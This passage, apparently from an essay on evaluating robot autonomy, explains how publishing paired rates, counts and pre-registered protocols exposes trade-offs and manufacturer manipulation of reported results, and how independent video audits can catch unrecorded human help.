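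The form shows readers when two robots' tasks are too different to compare. When the tasks match, readers can compare the robots by their own priorities instead of the authors'. For example, Guzman and colleagues prefer a melanoma detector that catches 96% of cancers and correctly clears 30% of harmless lesions to one that scores 90% on both, because a missed melanoma can be fatal. Whether they are right depends on how common melanoma is. If 50 of 1,000 lesions are cancerous, the first detector catches three more cancers and raises 570 more false alarms, or 190 for each extra cancer. If half of the lesions are cancerous, it raises only 10 more for each extra cancer. Percentages alone would hide this difference, as they would for a robot's failure detector, so the form includes counts and the mix of cases.

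Manufacturers could also manipulate the rates. They could choose the unit that gives the best results, test only easy cases, call a handover "routine help", or define failure so narrowly that few events qualify. They could also train supervisors to nudge the tissue before the robot signals for help. Publishing both rates makes some of these tricks harder, because if a manufacturer raises the autonomy rate by having the robot attempt doubtful steps instead of handing them over, the failure rate will tend to rise. Fixing the unit, the exclusions and the definition of failure in a public protocol before the trial prevents other tricks.

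Neither measure would detect small, unrecorded help like the nudged threads in the suturing-assistance experiment. To find it, someone outside the company would have to watch a random sample of full-length videos and recount the interventions. If their count is much higher than the company's, readers should distrust the published autonomy rate.
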